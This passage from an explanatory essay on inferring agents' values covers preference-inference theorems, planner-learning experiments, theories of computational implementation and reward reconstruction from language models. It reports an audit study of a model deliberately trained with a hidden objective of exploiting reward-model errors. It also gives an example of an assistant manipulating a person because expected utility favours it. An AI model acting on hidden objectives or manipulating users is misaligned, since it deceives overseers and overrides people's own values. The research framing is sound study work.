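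Their theorem assumes, without proof, that the pattern is hard to describe. Describing it must take more than 5*C* bits beyond the policy, where *C* is a constant large enough to cover each of the small additions, such as a minus sign or the lines that wrap a policy in a planner. The NeurIPS reviewer called this a strong assumption and noted that *C* could be large, but raised the paper's score after reading the authors' explanation.

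The assumption may be wrong, because the shortest program for a person's behaviour might work by planning towards goals, with the person's biases built in. The sensible pair would then be the shortest program, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they add code to it. The complexity of a sensible pair doesn't show that the degenerate pairs are shorter, since human behaviour is complicated too.

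This possibility is much more plausible for simulated agents than for people. In the grids that Shah and colleagues used, an agent can move in four directions or stay put, so listing its action on each of 100 open squares takes 232 bits. Listing the positions and utilities of the seven squares that have any utility, with 8 bits for each value, takes about 90. Over thousands of grids, a planner and a set of utilities describe the behaviour far more briefly than a list of moves does, because the experimenter used them to generate it. The shortest program for such an agent probably contains the planted utilities. Nobody knows whether the shortest program for a person contains anything like a utility function. A method that relied on simplicity could therefore pass a test on simulated agents and still fail on people.

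A preference for simplicity would hardly distinguish a utility function from its negative. If planner *d* produces a policy from utility function *U*, then a planner that reverses every sign before running *d* produces the same policy from −*U*. The second description differs only by a couple of minus signs. If these add six bits in total, a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit favours the original pair by 64 to 1. In a language whose built-in planning command minimises a quantity instead of maximising it, the prior could favour the reversed pair. No observation could correct this, because both pairs make the same predictions.

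So several steps of the argument depend on which languages Armstrong and Mindermann consider reasonable. They accept that someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is exceptionally short.

| Claim | Does it depend on the language? |
|---|---|
| Every utility function fits every policy | No |
| Worst-case regret is at least half the maximum | No |
| Degenerate pairs are barely longer than the policy | Yes. Wrapping a policy in a planner or a utility function must take little code |
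| A pair and its reversed version are about equally long | Yes. A minus sign must be cheap |
| The sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones | Yes. The agent's pattern of mistakes must also be hard to describe given its policy |

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising running time as well as length counts against a planner that checks every action against the policy, which is slow, but not against one that ignores utility, which runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring only the utility function to be simple favours a utility of zero everywhere, and requiring only the planner to be simple favours "pick the highest number". Requiring the planner and the utility function to be about equally complex rules out all three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we could use one of these pairs in half the states and another in the rest, which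 spreads the complexity between the planner and the utility function.

### Normative assumptions

The early version of the paper applies these results to the restaurant experiments of Evans and colleagues. Armstrong and Mindermann count only six planners in those experiments: a noisy but otherwise rational one, a Naive one and a Sophisticated one, each with and without full knowledge of which restaurants are open. None of the six works against its own utilities. Armstrong and Mindermann write that it is "no surprise" that the inference works well with so few planners. They add that this is not a criticism, because nobody can infer anything without some assumptions.

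A longer list of planners would have changed one result. From three episodes, the procedure gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café to donuts. Suppose we add a reversed version of every planner, with the same prior probability as the original, and let utilities be positive or negative with equal probability. Each reversed planner fits the episodes as well as the original but implies the opposite preference. The probability then becomes half of 0.59 plus half of 0.41, which is 0.50, and it would stay there even after a thousand episodes.

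Leaving out the reversed planners is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. It lets an observer choose between decompositions that produce the same policy. These decompositions also produce the same observations, so the assumption cannot come from watching the agent.

In another example, a contestant in a spelling bee gets a letter wrong, swears, calls himself an idiot and looks at his feet. An observer who makes no normative assumptions sees the swearing as just another action in his policy, and can't rule out that swearing was his goal. If the observer makes the natural assumption that expressions of regret are evidence about what a person values, the observer can conclude that he wanted to spell the word correctly.

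However, such an assumption can go wrong if an assistant takes it too literally. An assistant that tried to minimise signs of regret might keep people from discovering their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann hope for a small set of normative assumptions that an observer could extend to new cases. They think this is feasible because people largely agree about which behaviour is irrational. Simplicity also becomes useful at this stage, since it is simpler to suppose that most displays of shame have a similar meaning than that each has its own.

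Even if a normative assumption makes a bad decomposition unlikely, that decomposition may still cause harm. Suppose an assistant could manipulate someone into pursuing a goal that is very easy to achieve. The assistant is 99% sure that this would bypass the person's values, and leaves a 1% chance that the person really values whatever they are led to pursue. If it does nothing, the person gets a utility of 10 under either hypothesis. If it manipulates them, they get 9.95 under the likely hypothesis and 20 under the unlikely one. The expected utility of manipulation is therefore 10.05, so an assistant that maximised expected utility would manipulate them. Armstrong and Mindermann give a general version of this argument, in which the assistant chooses the new goal and so can look for one with a large utility under the unlikely hypothesis.

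Economists make comparable assumptions when they fix the utility of some reference action. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people who read serialised fiction one episode at a time. The researchers set the utility of giving up the story at zero, which lets them separate the pleasure of the current episode from the expected value of later ones. But this works only because they also assume that readers plan rationally, so it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

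### Learning the planner from simulated agents

Shah and colleagues tested two ways of adding just enough assumptions to make the inference possible. Their planner was a neural network that takes a grid and a set of utilities and returns a policy. Its layers imitate the steps of a standard planning algorithm. Training adjusts the network until its policies match the agent's. The same process can instead hold the network fixed and adjust the utilities until the predicted policy matches the agent's.

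Both methods assume that the agent plans in the same way in similar environments. This doesn't defeat the theorem by itself, since an agent that minimises −*U* on every grid also plans in the same way throughout. Each method therefore adds another assumption:

- **Some utilities are known.** The network trains on 7,000 grids for which the observer has both the policy and the planted utilities. The observer then freezes the network and infers the utilities on another 1,000 grids.
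- **The agent is close to optimal.** The network first trains on 7,000 simulated policies of a perfectly rational agent. The observer uses it to make a first guess at the utilities behind the real agent's 8,000 policies, then adjusts the network and the utilities together.

The grids were 14 squares by 14, with walls, seven squares that had positive or negative utility, and moves that sometimes slipped sideways.

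Six of the 12 simulated agents always took the action they judged best: an optimal agent, a Naive and a Sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted agent, one that overestimated how reliably its moves would work, and one that underestimated this. The other six were versions of these with softmax noise.

For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network on either simulated optimal agents or softmax ones and then froze it, which amounts to assuming that kind of planner. They also tried replacing the network with the exact planner for optimal agents. The score is again the share of the attainable utility that a perfect plan for the inferred utilities would earn. The table averages their results over the agents with and without noise.

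| Method | Six agents without noise | Six agents with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimality | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
| Assume softmax choice | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, some utilities known | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner, assume optimality | 96% | 48% | 71.9% |

Learning the planner gave the best averages, but mostly because it coped with agents both with and without noise. For agents without noise, it did no better on average than assuming optimality, even though five of the six had a bias. The test also didn't require a very accurate model of the bias, because the score depended mainly on identifying the square with the highest utility, as Shah explained in an interview with Filan (2020). An agent that reaches this square by an odd route still reveals where it is.

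Learning the planner helped most clearly with the noisy hyperbolic discounters. When some utilities were known, it earned 98.5% for the Naive agent and 98.8% for the Sophisticated one, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% for assuming softmax choice. The method that assumed only near-optimality earned 75.8% and 77.0%, about the same as assuming softmax choice.

The exact planner outscored both learning methods on every agent without noise, although it ignored the agents' biases. For these agents, the network's inaccuracy did more harm than a wrong assumption about bias. The experiment dates from 2019, so the size of that loss may be a poor guide to newer networks. But exact planning did not protect against a wrong assumption about noise, and adding softmax noise to the optimal agent reduced the exact planner's score to 8.7%.

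### Would the assumptions hold for people?

The two methods succeeded on agents that met or nearly met their assumptions. Each of the 12 agents used the same planner on every grid, and most were reasonably good at the task. Shah and colleagues expect people's biases to differ between tasks, because people rely on rules of thumb that suit particular kinds of problems.

"The same planner" is also hard to define. Shah told Filan that he couldn't write down a formal definition, because a single planner could contain a separate instruction for every environment. The experiment used one network for all the grids and relied on neural networks' tendency to learn simple rules. So simplicity does help the inference, alongside the assumption of near-optimality or the known utilities.

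Only the network's starting point reflected the assumption of near-optimality. Filan objected that the strength of this assumption would depend on incidental choices, such as the length of training and the size of each adjustment. Long enough training could move the network far from optimal planning. He suggested penalising the network for moving away from its starting point, and Shah agreed that this would probably be easier to control.

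Known utilities are harder to obtain from people than from programs. Filan mentioned that experimental economists sometimes pay participants in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they should be worth twice as much as one, regardless of how the participant values money. An experimenter could use this method to give a human subject known utilities, at least for the length of a task. But the method assumes that people value chances in proportion to their probability, and someone who misjudges probabilities may not. The planner that the observer learned from such a task might also differ from the one the person uses when deciding whether to smoke.

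Some direct evidence suggests that the usual simulated agents differ from people. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes observable differences between human data and data generated under the field's standard assumptions. A method that learns its planner from data might adapt to these differences, but the 2019 experiment did not test this because it included no human data.

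### Accurate predictions from worthless values

Shah and colleagues also ran a version that adjusted the network and the utilities together from a random start, without first training the network on optimal agents. This is close to the situation in the theorem, with the single planner as the only added assumption. Planning with the inferred utilities earned 2.6% of the attainable reward. Shah told Filan that random utilities would earn about zero, since positive and negative values were roughly balanced on these grids.

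They then measured how well each method predicted the agent's actions on new grids, which had the same utilities but different walls. The results for the optimal agent were:

| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Attainable utility earned |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the planner from a random start | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Learn the planner, starting near optimal | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learn the planner, some utilities known | 62.0% | 86.9% |
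| Assume optimality | 61.3% | 87.3% |
| Assume softmax choice | 59.8% | 73.9% |
| Exact planner, assume optimality | 25.7% | 98.1% |

For the optimal agent, the method that predicted best was the worst at inferring utilities, and vice versa. The version with a random start also predicted the other five agents without noise better than any rival did, by 7 to 9 percentage points.

Ties partly explain the exact planner's low accuracy. Several actions are often equally good, as when a target lies diagonally across open floor, so a planner that has the right target may still predict the wrong first step. Such errors don't matter when the aim is to earn utility for the agent.

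The opposite failure is harder to notice. Together, the network and the utilities it learned from a random start predicted each agent's moves around walls that were not in the training data, so they must have contained information about where the agent was heading. But only that network could use the information in that form. When Shah and colleagues gave the same utilities to a perfect planner, its behaviour had almost nothing to do with what the agent valued. The score was 2.6% for all 12 agents, which suggests that the planner behaved in much the same way whichever agent the network had been trained on.

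The inferred utilities were not the planted ones with the signs reversed, which would have scored far below zero. Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs are convenient for proofs, but a learning method can also arrive at a decomposition that has no such simple description. Excluding planners that work against their own utilities would not have ruled out the planner inferred here.

Of the six versions, the one that started at random predicted behavior best but inferred the wrong values, a risk Steinhardt and Evans had warned about. Shah and colleagues could tell only because they had set the simulated agents' utilities themselves. With recordings of people, they would have had only the accuracy figures, and that version would have looked like the best.

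## Does reading the agent's internal workings settle what it values?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns an observer who knows only the agent's policy. Ku's specification starts from a causal model of the brain, which contains much more information than the policy. Two agents can behave identically in every situation and still compute their behaviour differently. An observer who can see an agent's internal workings may therefore be able to reject some decompositions that fit the behaviour perfectly.

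### Two circuits with one policy

Suppose an agent smokes whenever someone offers it a cigarette. An experimenter can wire this agent's circuit in at least two ways. Each version has a sensor that detects an offer and two inner nodes, X and Y, that switch on whenever the sensor does.

In the torn circuit, X promotes smoking and Y inhibits it, but X overrides Y when both are on. The agent therefore accepts an offer if X is on or Y is off. The experimenter planted a utility function that favours abstaining, and thinks of X as a craving and Y as the wish to quit. In the direct circuit, the sensor triggers smoking by itself, X and Y have no effect, and the planted utility function favours smoking.

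The experimenter could not tell the circuits apart by recording every node, because X and Y switch on at the same moments in both. They have to interfere with the nodes during an offer.

| Intervention | Torn circuit | Direct circuit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Smokes | Smokes |
| Hold X off | Abstains | Smokes |
| Hold Y off | Smokes | Smokes |
| Hold both off | Smokes | Smokes |

Only one of the interventions reveals a difference, and it puts the torn circuit in a state the circuit never reaches on its own. A causal model covers such states, so it shows that something in the torn circuit opposes smoking, which no record of the agent's choices could show. To use this information, a specification needs a rule for deciding which algorithm a circuit runs.

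### When does a brain run an algorithm?

Ku's rule, which the counter had to satisfy, comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. It requires that mapping the brain's state to the algorithm's and then stepping the algorithm gives the same result as stepping the brain and then mapping. Chalmers developed his account in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), replying to Hilary Putnam's claimed proof that every ordinary open physical system, even a rock, implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them.

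Putnam's argument starts from the premise that a rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation from outside keeps changing it. Suppose we watch a rock for seven minutes and want to show that it implements a machine alternating between states A and B. We label the rock's physical states in minutes 1, 3, 5 and 7 as A, and those in minutes 2, 4 and 6 as B. Under these labels, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. We could just as easily label the states "sees a cigarette", "wishes to abstain", "smokes anyway" and so on, and the rock would then fit the description of a reluctant smoker.

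Chalmers objects that these labels fit only a single run, whereas a machine's rule also covers what would happen in other circumstances. The rock would have to make each transition reliably, whatever the weather, and have states corresponding to any part of the machine that this run never used. A map that doesn't meet these requirements captures only a trace, the sequence of states on one occasion. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replies by defending a weaker claim than Putnam's, namely that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of a given program. Ku's specification requires more than a trace. According to *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, its procedure looks at a brain's responses to all possible inputs.

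But Chalmers also shows that the stricter requirements are too easy to meet for simple machines. A rock with a clock and a dial can run any machine that takes no inputs. The clock is any part that reliably steps through a sequence, and the dial is any part that stays where someone puts it. Clock positions stand for the machine's successive states. Turning the dial gives a new sequence, which can stand for states that the first sequence missed.

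Machines with inputs are harder to imitate, but a system that gives the right outputs can imitate one if it also has a dial and a memory of all its inputs. Chalmers imagines two machines that output zero whatever number they receive. One does nothing else, while the other first checks whether the number is prime. If we add a dial and an input memory to the simple machine, it meets the formal condition for running the prime test. To construct the map, we use the memory to work out what stage the prime tester would have reached, and label the simple machine's state as that stage.

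This result casts doubt on the idea that internal structure can distinguish agents with the same policy. Chalmers notes that, under the loose condition, anyone with the right behaviour would run a given automaton as long as they carried a video camera and a dial.

Chalmers's remedy is to divide the algorithm's state into parts and require each part to correspond to a separate region of the physical system. Every combination of the parts must then lead to the right next state. For the torn smoker, X is the craving and Y is the wish to quit, so X off and Y on must lead to abstaining. The direct circuit fails because it smokes even in that state. An impostor could still pass if every region recorded the state of every other region, but with three regions it would have to triple in size at each step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size.

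Chalmers leaves open whether requiring separate regions is too strict, since computers often move a variable around in memory and a brain might do something similar. The remedy also allows one system to run several algorithms at once. Chalmers accepts this, since a computer can run two programs and a single machine might in principle support two minds. The philosopher Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation all allow a system to run different complex automata simultaneously. This is more of a problem for a value specification than for a theory of computation, because the specification has to return one utility function per brain.

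### Counting the explanations of a small network

In very small neural networks, researchers can count how many algorithms meet conditions of this kind. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on logic tasks and listed the possible explanations. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm could compute it as "either input, but not both" or as "the left input without the right, or the right without the left".

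The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues searched it in two directions:

- **From circuit to algorithm.** They cut out every possible subnetwork and kept the ones that still computed XOR perfectly. For each neuron in these circuits, they listed the logic gates that its activity could represent. A reading had to pass a consistency test much like Ku's. There were 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 in total.
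- **From algorithm to circuit.** They took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate results. To pass, a mapping had to predict exactly how the output would change when they transplanted internal states from one run into another. They found 159 mappings that passed, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

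The totals probably exaggerate the difficulty for value extraction. Many of the explanations place the same algorithm in different neurons, which would not matter if the algorithm had the same utilities in each place. Many also ignore part of the network. But Méloux and colleagues left out some possibilities to keep the search manageable, such as gates spread over several neurons in the circuit-first search.

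More encouragingly, when they trained a network of fixed size on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell, at least up to four gates. A brain uses the same neurons for many tasks, so its explanations may be more tightly constrained than those of a network trained only on XOR. But a brain is also much larger, which may allow more explanations, and these experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

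### Maps that do the computing themselves

Méloux and colleagues used simple maps, in which a neuron's activity counted as 0 or 1 depending on the interval it fell in. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed maps of any complexity. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm for a task can then be mapped onto any neural network that performs it. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Every layer must preserve enough information to identify the input and must be able to produce every output. The network also needs enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

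The requirement to preserve the input plays the same role as the memory in Chalmers's example. If a layer's activity identifies the input, a powerful enough map can compute what the algorithm would do with that input and label the activity accordingly. The theorem covers only internal states that some input could produce, so it doesn't contradict Chalmers's stricter condition, which covers every combination of the parts.

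Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such maps are easy to find. In one task, a network received four short lists of numbers and had to decide whether the first pair matched, whether the second pair matched, and whether the two answers were the same. The researchers trained three types of map to align the network with an algorithm that makes both comparisons separately. One type used individual neurons, another used linear combinations of neurons, and the most powerful was a neural network. They scored each map by the share of transplants after which the network's output changed as the algorithm predicted.

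With linear maps, the score dropped sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that the network had finished comparing the pairs by then. With the powerful maps, the score was nearly perfect in every layer. These maps even scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The candidate algorithm records the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. The researchers tried to align this algorithm with models of 31 million to 410 million parameters.

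| Model | Could it do the task? | Result with a powerful map |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes, random weights | No | Perfect alignment |
| 31 and 70 million parameters, fully trained | No | Aligned, but less accurately |
| 410 million parameters, throughout training | Only from about step 3,000 | Near-perfect alignment at every step |

A model with random weights can't have been running an algorithm for choosing the right name, so training the map must have supplied most of the algorithm. An experimenter who tested a value specification with such a map could plant one utility function, recover a different one, and still get a perfect score on the transplants, which would seem to confirm the result.

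Restricting the maps to linear ones gave more sensible results. A linear map came close to perfect alignment only with the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, which could do the task. However, Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map might miss. They see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Ku's implementation map has no such restriction, so the specification must rely on its other criteria to exclude overly complex maps.

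### Could Ku's other criteria break the ties?

Ku's other criteria in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* are ambition, compression, coherence and instrumental rationality. Nobody appears to have applied them to the networks above, but we can work out roughly what result each would give.

The ambition criterion would count against the explanations in Méloux and colleagues' experiment that leave out much of the network. The compression criterion would help most against Sutter and colleagues' maps, provided it counts the length of the map as well as the algorithm. A map that does the computing itself is long and leaves most of what the random network does unexplained, so using it doesn't shorten the description of the network.

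Compression is less useful for choosing between algorithms of similar length, because their ranking can depend on the language they are written in. "Either input, but not both" takes four operations when written with *and*, *or* and *not*, while "the left without the right, or the right without the left" takes five. If the language has a single operation for "this without that", each takes three. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity could settle which explanation is right. They ask why an entirely different explanation should be rejected because it involves one more node.

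Coherence and rationality don't apply to logic gates, which have no beliefs or preferences. They do apply to the torn smoker, but a criterion based on instrumental rationality would give the wrong answer. The experimenter planted Y, a preference for abstaining, so the agent acts against its preference every time it accepts a cigarette. If X were the preference instead, the agent would always be doing what it prefers. The criterion would therefore select X, which implies that the agent wants to smoke.

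Ku could reply that the rationality criterion also covers higher-order preferences. Suppose the smoker's brain contained a standard for deciding which urges to endorse, and the craving failed it. An interpretation that made sense of this standard might score better overall, even if it implied that smoking each cigarette was a mistake. But the specification would have to find the standard using the same kind of map, and the torn circuit is too simple to contain such a standard. Researchers could therefore test whether the criterion helps or hurts by planting utilities in agents with a few more parts.

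### A microprocessor as a brain

Some tests have used a much larger system with a known design. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether popular neuroscience methods would produce correct explanations if the data were unlimited. Nobody could check this on a brain, so they used the microprocessor from an early games console. Engineers understand this chip at every level, and a simulation let the researchers record from or disable any part of it.

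Jonas and Kording treated three video games as the chip's behaviours. In one experiment, they imitated studies of brain damage by removing transistors one at a time and checking which games still started. Removing certain transistors stopped only one of the games. A neuroscientist might have concluded that these transistors were responsible for Donkey Kong, say, when they actually performed simple operations that weren't specific to any game. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods revealed interesting structure in the data but did not meaningfully describe how the chip processes information.

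An observer could make the same mistake with the torn circuit. Holding X off stops the smoking, so the observer might call X the smoking node. That name would fit X's effect during an offer, but X might equally serve other urges that the experiment did not include. Ku's specification would at least have to account for the chip's behaviour as a whole, so it is less exposed to errors from disabling one part at a time. The experiment also shows a harder problem, which is that even a complete record of the parts doesn't describe their purpose.

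### Which parts are beliefs and which are preferences?

Stuart Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020) makes a more general argument by distinguishing three levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge is knowledge of its policy. White-box knowledge is knowledge of the algorithm that produces the policy, including how its modules connect. Structured white-box knowledge adds labels for the modules, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". Full access at one level gives full knowledge only at that level, so someone with a perfect record of a brain's workings would still have to infer the labels.

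The difficulty is illustrated by a simple heating agent that has two inner nodes and presses a switch whenever they differ. We could interpret the left node as the belief that the room is warm and the right node as the desire for a warm room. When the left is off and the right is on, the agent believes the room is cold, wants it warm, and presses the switch. But the rule treats both nodes alike, so we can swap the labels. The same state then means that the agent believes the room is warm and wants it cold. Both interpretations are coherent, rational and equally simple, and they predict the same result for every intervention on the two nodes.

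We can decide which node is the belief by looking at where the nodes get their information. If a thermometer controls the left node and the right node rarely changes, it is natural to call the left node the belief. Armstrong suggests assuming that observations should affect preferences much less, or much more slowly, than beliefs. This works for the heating agent but has exceptions in people, whose desire for lunch comes and goes within hours while their belief that the Earth is round may last a lifetime.

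Armstrong calls these structural assumptions, and they extend the normative assumptions of his earlier work with Mindermann. Other such assumptions might be that a certain behaviour shows a bias, or that shouting and a red face mean anger. He argues that someone has to add them explicitly, because observations can only reveal the algorithm. Choosing the simplest labelling doesn't remove this need, because an observer can shrink "beliefs" and "preferences" to channels that only pass information along, and call everything else the action selector. That labelling is simpler because it doesn't have to specify where one module ends and the next begins, but it amounts to the degenerate planner that ignores utility.

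One commenter on Armstrong's post objected that good divisions into modules make a description shorter. For example, an account of a hockey game is shorter if it separates what the teams want from how they play, because when they switch ends after the first period, only the goal each team is attacking has to change. An algorithm looking for a compact description might therefore discover preferences without being told to. Ku's compression criterion depends on something like this being true. Armstrong replied that the division that gives the shortest description is probably not the one that best isolates preferences, but he agreed that this was worth investigating empirically.

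The other commenter asked what would happen if no part of the agent corresponded to its preferences. Preferences might be something observers calculate from many parts, so there would be no module to label. Armstrong accepted that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, and suggested that an interpretation might become natural once someone had defined preferences carefully enough.

The torn circuit poses a stronger version of Armstrong's problem than the heating agent does. Suppose another experimenter builds the same circuit but plants a preference for smoking, and thinks of X as the agent's enjoyment of cigarettes and Y as a groundless anxiety that someone drilled into it. The two agents have the same policy, the same internal states and the same response to every intervention, and their nodes get the same information from the same sensor. Any procedure that reads only the circuit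 must give both agents the same values, so its answer will contradict one of the experimenters' accounts.

One could conclude that the planted utility was never in the circuit and existed only in the experimenter's notes. This is reasonable for an agent with four parts. To run a test, then, the experimenter must build an agent in which the planted utility does something that the planted bias doesn't, so that the label "preference" describes a difference in how the agent works. For instance, the wish to quit could also lead the agent to avoid shops that sell cigarettes, or to accept a treatment that removes the craving.

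### Language models trained towards a known objective

Researchers can run a version of the test on language models, which are far more complex agents. A common training method starts with a reward model, a network that scores responses and is usually trained on people's comparisons of them. Developers then tune a language model to earn high scores without moving too far from its original behaviour. Researchers who know the reward model can check whether a procedure recovers it.

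Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, did this with five known reward models. Their procedure uses only the model's responses to the same prompts before and after tuning. They assume that tuning multiplied the probability of each response by exp(reward/β), then rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. The number β sets how strongly the tuning discourages change. This is softmax choice weighted by the original model's probabilities.

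For example, suppose that before tuning, a model gave each of two answers to a question 20% of the time. After tuning, it gives the first 40% of the time and the second 10%. The first answer's probability has doubled and the second's has halved, so their rewards differ by β × ln 4, or 1.39β. As with α in the earlier examples, an observer who doesn't know β can't determine the scale of the rewards.

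Real answers are too varied to count in this way, so Beigi and colleagues trained a scoring network to pick out the tuned model's answer when it was mixed with four from the original model. A network that does this well will provably assign scores that match the reward, apart from a constant for each prompt.

| Test on the five reward models | Range of results |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation between reconstructed and known rewards | 0.81 to 0.89 |
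| Agreement on which of two responses is better | 83.8% to 87.8% |
| Overlap between the top-scoring 10% of responses | 88.9% to 93.2% |

They also tuned the original model again, this time on the reconstructed reward. A judge model compared the new model's responses with those of the model tuned on the known reward, and preferred the new model's between 45.8% and 49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean they were equally good. This is a harder test than correlation, because tuning pushes a model towards whatever responses the reward overrates.

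These are strong results for such complex agents, but the reconstructed reward still disagreed with the known one on about one in seven pairs of responses. The observers also had two advantages they would lack with people. They knew roughly how the reward had changed the model's behaviour, because the formula they assumed is the theoretical solution to the tuning problem. They could also compare the agent with a version of itself from before it acquired the objective.

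IR3 examines the internal workings of the reconstructed reward network, not those of the language model, and breaks that network down into features that people can interpret. In a model that had learned to give long-winded answers, Beigi and colleagues identified 22 suspicious features, including ones for restating a point, adding needless caveats and padding lists. These features show what the reconstruction responds to, which may differ from how the language model produces its answers.

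Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere tested internal access more directly in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). They trained a language model with the hidden objective of exploiting known errors in reward models. For instance, the model learned from invented documents that reward models score recipes higher when they contain chocolate, and it began adding chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three of them found it, using methods that included examining the model's internal features, probing its behaviour and searching its training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

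The comparison suggests that access helps, but the evidence is weak because only one team failed. It also doesn't show how much reading the model's internals helped, since the successful teams had the training data too, which contained documents about the errors the model was exploiting. A specification that reads brains would have no such documents.

### Is a training objective what the model values?

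A simulated agent's program uses its planted utility function every time the agent chooses, whereas a language model's reward model shapes its parameters during training and plays no part afterwards. The training objective is the language model's value in the sense that it explains why the model behaves as it does and often predicts what it will do in situations like those in training. But the model may have learned a different goal that led to similar behaviour.

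Suppose a reward model scores answers only by their accuracy, and in 95% of the training examples the longest answer is also the most accurate. A language model trained on this reward might learn to prefer long answers. If we then scored value-extraction procedures by their agreement with the reward, one that wrongly returned "accuracy" would score higher than one that correctly returned "length", because length disagrees with the reward in the other 5% of cases. Comparing a procedure's output with the training reward therefore can't distinguish a failure to extract the model's values from a failure to instil them.

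The ambiguity also affects how we interpret IR3. Where its reconstruction disagrees with the known reward, the procedure may have made an error, or the tuned model may never have learned that part of the reward. Beigi and colleagues aim for an objective that explains the change in the model's behaviour, which is more modest and easier to defend than claiming to recover the exact reward used in training.

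Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by checking separately that the model has learned the objective. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit reward-model errors but left some of the errors out of that training. The model had been trained on text describing the omitted errors, and it exploited those too. This is hard to explain as a collection of separate habits and is better evidence of a general objective. But the check relies on behaviour, so it can't show which part of the model holds the objective or whether the model has other, conflicting goals.

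## What is the right answer when a specification idealises values?

A planted utility function is the right answer for a specification that recovers an agent's current values, but not for one like Ku's that idealises them. Suppose an agent values smoking because of advertising, but has a standard that rejects any value acquired that way. An idealising specification that returned the planted utility for smoking would have failed. To score the test, the experimenter needs a second planted answer, the utility function the agent would reach on reflection.

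### Decisions about what to value

*New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* calls this second function the brain's rational utility function. The brain would reach it by making decisions that better satisfy its higher-order preferences, or standards, while avoiding "unrelated distortions of value", meaning changes in value with any other cause.

The specification simulates the agent's possible futures, so it has to allow for distortions from the particular circumstances of each simulation. For example, a simulated smoker might take up gambling because of the company it happens to keep. The specification gives such a future less weight because its agential identity is low.

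The definition classifies a change by its cause, regardless of its direction. One simulated smoker might quit by applying its standard about advertising, and another because a head injury destroyed its taste for smoking. Both end up with the same utility function, but the second change is a distortion. A test should include both futures, because a procedure that looked only at the final values could not tell them apart.

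### One person's bias, another's taste

A commenter on the outline objected that one person's bias may be another's taste, and asked how the procedure would distinguish them. Ku replied that distortions are changes that do not come from satisfying the agent's own higher-order criteria. The definition does not single out biases, although Ku expects it to cover them.

On this account, the same change can be a distortion in one agent and not in another. Suppose two agents see a cigarette advertisement during a simulated future and start smoking. The first has the standard against advertising, so the change is a distortion. The second has a standard of trying whatever is fashionable, so the change follows from its own standards. The two agents make a good pair of test cases because they differ in one planted standard and have different right answers.

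The commenter also asked whether a standard could itself be a distortion. Ku would not call it one, even if the agent ended up rejecting it, and compares a rejected standard to a reason that other reasons overrule. The agent can evaluate a standard only by its other standards, or by the same one if it applies to itself. For example, a standard of keeping the values held longest would meet its own criterion if the agent had held it since childhood. But if the agent had picked it up from a whisky advertisement, it would fail the standard against advertising.

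This reply answers the original objection because it gives a way to classify any change in an agent whose standards are known. It doesn't determine what happens when those standards conflict.

Another worry was that removing distortions would remove much of what makes people different. Ku mostly doubts that there are norms common to all agents, and notes that even a shared norm can preserve differences if it depends on a person's current state. For example, two people who both follow a norm of keeping their longest-held values will usually keep different values.

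### Planting the result of reflection

The experimenter can't get the second answer by running the specification, because the specification's output would then match the answer by definition. Simulating the agent's future and reading off its final values is hardly more independent, since that is most of what Ku's specification does.

It is safer to work backwards from the idealised values. The experimenter could start with an agent that gives friendship a utility of 5 and running a utility of 2, then add a utility of 4 for smoking, a record that this value came from advertising, and a standard by which the agent rejects values with that origin. The experimenter then knows, before simulating anything, that the agent's utilities are 5, 2 and 4 now and would be 5, 2 and 0 after reflection. Knowing both sets also helps to diagnose a failure. A procedure that returned 5, 2 and 4 would have identified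 the current values correctly but failed to idealise them, while one that returned 1, 6 and 0 would have removed the value for smoking but got the other two wrong.

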